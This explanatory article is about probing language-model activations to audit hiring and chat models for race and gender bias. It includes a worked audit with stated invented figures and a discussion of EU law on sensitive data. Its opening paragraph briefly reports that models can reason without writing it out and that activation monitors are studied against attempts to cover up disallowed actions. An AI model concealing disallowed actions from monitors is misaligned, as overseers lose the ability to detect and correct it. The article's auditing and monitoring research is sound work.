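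Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic therefore considers it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect activations. It already runs some in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. The team studies misaligned behaviour, such as attempts to cover up disallowed actions, so its work doesn't show how well such monitors would detect racial bias in hiring.

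Asking a model directly can also give a false impression. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked GPT-5 to choose between a stereotypically male and a stereotypically female job, using 200 pairs such as doctor and nurse. When users asked "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined over 98 per cent of the time and asked for more context. It did answer when the prompt left out the user's gender but included a note, written to imitate a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, that the user did a certain sport.

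For sports associated with men, GPT-5 recommended the stereotypically male job in 82.7 per cent of cases. The paper gives a figure of 62.5 per cent for sports associated with women, but is unclear about what this measures. The main text describes it as the share of male jobs, which would make the difference 20 percentage points. A figure caption suggests that it is the share of answers that fit the stereotype for women, which would mean that 37.5 per cent were male jobs and the difference is 45 points. On either reading, an auditor who asked only the direct question would have missed the effect.

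However, GPT-5 may have associated boxing directly with physical jobs such as carpentry, without inferring anyone's gender. First names are better evidence because a name is relevant to the choice of sport only through what it suggests about the person. GPT-OSS recommended dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often to users with women's names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often to users with men's names. The test used only five names for each gender.

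Probes can help explain why a model's career advice varies with the sport mentioned in a prompt, which comparing answers alone can't do. In an open model such as GPT-OSS, a researcher could leave the sport in the prompt, remove the gender direction and ask for advice again. If the advice then varied less with the sport, and random edits didn't have the same result, at least part of the sport's effect would depend on what the direction encodes. If nothing changed, the model might be linking sports to jobs directly.

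Internal measurements might also give early warning of bias. In models that seemed fair under short prompts, Karvonen and Marks estimated which internal features most affected the yes-or-no answers. Models with more race- or gender-related features in that group tended to have larger gaps under realistic prompts. Karvonen and Marks treat this result as exploratory because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis. They also could not consistently predict which anti-discrimination instructions would fail.

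### Two ways to misread a probe

Being able to decode race from a model's activations on a CV does not prove bias, because the model may not use the information. If a regulator treated decodability as a violation, nearly every capable model would fail. Developers would also have a reason to delete whatever linear probes can find, but the model could still reach the same decision in other ways.

A model may be biased even if a probe finds nothing. The CVs may contain too few cues, or the model may encode race in a form that the probe can't detect. A null result from even a well-designed probe can't rule out indirect discrimination, such as that caused by the rule about breaks in employment.

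### One audit from claim to report

Suppose a company uses an open model to choose whom to interview for IT jobs. Jamal, a rejected applicant, complains that the model marks down Black applicants. The company replies that its form doesn't ask about race and that the model's written reasons never mention it. The company then hires an auditor, Ines, and gives her access to the model's weights. The figures below are invented.

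Ines starts with a claim that her tests could refute: "If two CVs are otherwise the same, the model is less likely to recommend an interview when the name suggests a Black applicant than when it suggests a White one." She uses two labelling rules, one based on the race that most people in a survey associate with the name, and the other on a statement in the cover letter, such as membership of an association of Black engineers. For comparison, some letters mention an engineering association with no link to race. She writes all the CVs and letters herself, so she uses no real applicant's data.

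A probe trained on names has an AUC of 0.97 on names it has not seen, but only 0.71 on the letters. The model's activations therefore distinguish the two sets of names, but the probe's direction captures only part of what the statements convey. Ines can't yet conclude anything about decisions from these results.

She next works out how many CVs she needs. Each CV has two versions that differ only in the name, and only the pairs with different decisions reveal a gap. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap at 5 per cent significance, the approximate number of pairs is

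n ≈ 7.84 × share of pairs with different decisions / gap²

If she expects the decisions to differ in 10 per cent of pairs and wants to detect a gap of 3 percentage points, she needs 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.03², or about 870 pairs. She writes 1,000 different CVs, because repeated decisions about the same CV would not be independent.

She also compares pairs of White names to see how often any change of name alters a decision. She then removes the name direction with the midpoint edit. As a control, she does the same with 20 random directions, scaling those edits to change the activations by as much as the real one.

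| Model | Names compared | Only first version invited | Only second version invited | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | White and Black | 85 | 35 | 5.0 |
| Unedited | White and White | 31 | 29 | 0.2 |
| Name direction removed | White and Black | 34 | 26 | 0.8 |
| Random direction removed (average of 20) | White and Black | 83 | 36 | 4.7 |

To test the 5-point gap, Ines uses McNemar's test, as Karvonen and Marks did. It divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum: (85 − 35)/√120 = 4.6. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 200,000 audits.

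The decisions differed for 120 CVs, but Ines can't attribute all of these differences to race, because swapping one White name for another changed 60 decisions. After she removes the name direction, the number of differing decisions falls to 60 and the gap nearly closes. The share of applicants invited hardly moves, and a relevant certificate helps as much as before, so the edit hasn't just made the model invite more applicants or ignore details in the CVs. But 1,000 pairs are too few to rule out a remaining gap of about 2 points.

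However, the model invites applicants whose letters mention the association of Black engineers 3 points more often than those whose letters mention the other association. Removing the name direction lowers this gap only to 2.6 points. An audit would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether the model favours Black applicants, depending on whether it used only names or only letters.

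Ines also edits dialect, college and neighbourhood, with a placebo for each, before she writes her report. The table lists possible results of an audit like hers and what she could say about each.

| Result | Sentence it permits |
|---|---|
| AUC of 0.97 on new names, no test of decisions | "The model's activations distinguish the two sets of names." |
| AUC of 0.55 on 100 anonymised CVs, five with a cue | "The test was too small to show whether the model infers race from such CVs." |
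| AUC of about 0.5 on 1,000 CVs that all contain a name | "Linear probes found no difference between the names at the layers tested." |
| Names change interview rates; removal closes the gap and random edits don't | "The names affect who gets an interview, and the effect depends on something along this direction." |
| Names change interview rates; removal leaves the gap open | "The names affect who gets an interview. The audit did not find out how." |
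| Equal interview rates, but more changed decisions than with two White names | "The names change individual decisions without favouring either group overall." |
| Equal interview rates, and no more changed decisions than with two White names | "For these names, CVs and prompts, any gap is probably smaller than 2 points." |
| Names and letters have opposite effects | "Whether the model favours or disfavours Black applicants depends on how the CV signals race." |

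None of these sentences is a claim that the model acted wrongfully. Ines can add an argument that it did, but she should label it as one. The argument is strong for names, because a name has nothing to do with IT skills. Dialect is harder to judge, because an employer might reasonably want formal English from someone who writes to customers. A court might accept that reason for some jobs but not others.

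### People the categories leave out

Ines labelled her CVs "Black" or "White". Karvonen and Marks used the same two racial labels, along with "male" and "female", and acknowledge this as a limitation. A probe trained on these labels will place an applicant of Pakistani descent somewhere between Black and White, but the position may mean little. Removing the probe's direction may also leave a gap between Asian and White applicants unchanged, because that gap could depend on a different direction.

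Testing one category at a time can hide unfair treatment of people who belong to two groups. Suppose a model invites these shares of applicants:

| | Women (per cent) | Men (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 40 | 50 |
| White | 50 | 40 |

The average invitation rate is 45 per cent for Black applicants, White applicants, women and men. Separate audits of race and gender would therefore show no gap, although the model invites Black women 10 points less often than White women or Black men. To detect this difference, the auditor has to compare all four combinations of race and gender.

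Most of these studies leave out non-binary people. Chen and colleagues dropped the non-binary label but argued that their system could still represent a user as neither male nor female, or as strongly both, because it had a separate probe for each label. This doesn't work with only two labels in the data, because both probes learn to separate the men's conversations from the women's, just with the labels swapped. Fully trained logistic regression therefore gives the "female" probe the same weights as the "male" probe with the signs reversed, and the two probabilities always add up to 1. A reading of 50 per cent could come from a non-binary user or from someone who has revealed nothing about their gender.

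### When a probe labels real users

Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard that used the probes to show people their apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status during a chat. Users could change each reading, which steered the model. Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, tried it while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan.

On the synthetic conversations, the probes for age, gender and education had an average accuracy of 96 per cent. For the participants, the average was 78 per cent after six turns. Average accuracy over all turns was 70.4 per cent for men and 58.6 per cent for women, but the difference could be due to chance because there were only eight men and eleven women.

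One man who had not stated his gender saw the dashboard show "female" while the model suggested dresses. The probe had his gender wrong but apparently reflected how the model was treating him, and the researchers saw this happen several times. Because a good probe will reproduce the model's mistakes, an auditor who wants to know what a model infers should not judge the probe only by how well it matches users' self-descriptions. A better check would count how often the model's answers fit the probe's reading when the probe and the user disagree.

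Participants also found differences in the model's answers by changing the readings. When one set his socioeconomic status to low, the model shortened his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. A woman got answers she considered better after setting her gender to male. These answers came from steering, so they don't show that the model would treat poorer users or women this way in an ordinary conversation.

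Five participants described the readings as uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy, including the possible use of the readings for targeted advertising. Most still wanted to see them, and rated this wish at 6.1 out of 7 on average. The dashboard showed participants the readings, but a company could run the same probes without telling anyone.

The risk is greater for race and politics, where a wrong label could expose someone to discrimination or harassment. Even an accurate probe makes many such errors when the group being identified is small. Suppose 5 per cent of users support a banned party, and a probe correctly classifies 90 per cent of supporters and 90 per cent of everyone else. Of every 1,000 users, it correctly labels 45 as supporters and wrongly labels 95 as supporters, so about two thirds of the people it labels as supporters do not support the party.

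### What EU law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists racial or ethnic origin and political opinions among these categories. Gender and nationality are not special categories, but the GDPR still protects them as ordinary personal data.

The restriction extends to some inferences. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can belong to a special category if they reveal a sensitive trait indirectly, as the name of someone's partner can reveal sexual orientation. In 2023 it added that the restriction applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A company that runs a probe for party affiliation on an identifiable user's messages and stores the result is therefore probably handling sensitive data, even if the result is wrong.

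Yet a company may need such data to find out whether its model discriminates. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, discusses this clash between data-protection and non-discrimination law in connection with Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act. That provision let providers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced it in July 2026 with a broader Article 4a. This also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. They may process sensitive data only where strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and only if:

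- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough;
- they limit its reuse and protect it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms;
- only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality;
- no other party receives or accesses it;
- they delete it once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends;
- their records explain why they needed it.

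Before the change, the EU's data-protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep the exception strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review.

If the company were in the EU, Ines's audit would fit these rules well, because her applicants are invented and she doesn't need sensitive data. If she wanted to compare the probe with real applicants' own descriptions of their race, the company would have to show that invented CVs were not enough. The ban on access by other parties could also be a problem, since Ines is an outside auditor. She might be able to work within the company's systems under its authority, but Article 4a doesn't specify whether she would still count as an "other party".

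The AI Act does not yet require the company to run such tests. It classes screening job applicants as high-risk, but the rules for high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Article 4a already applies, partly so that providers can prepare. For systems that are not high-risk, it permits bias tests but does not require them.

None of the four attributes in the dashboard that Chen and colleagues built is on the GDPR's list, but some participants suggested adding ethnicity, which is. Showing users a guess about their ethnicity is not in itself a test for bias, so a company whose dashboard did this would probably need another legal ground, such as each user's explicit consent.
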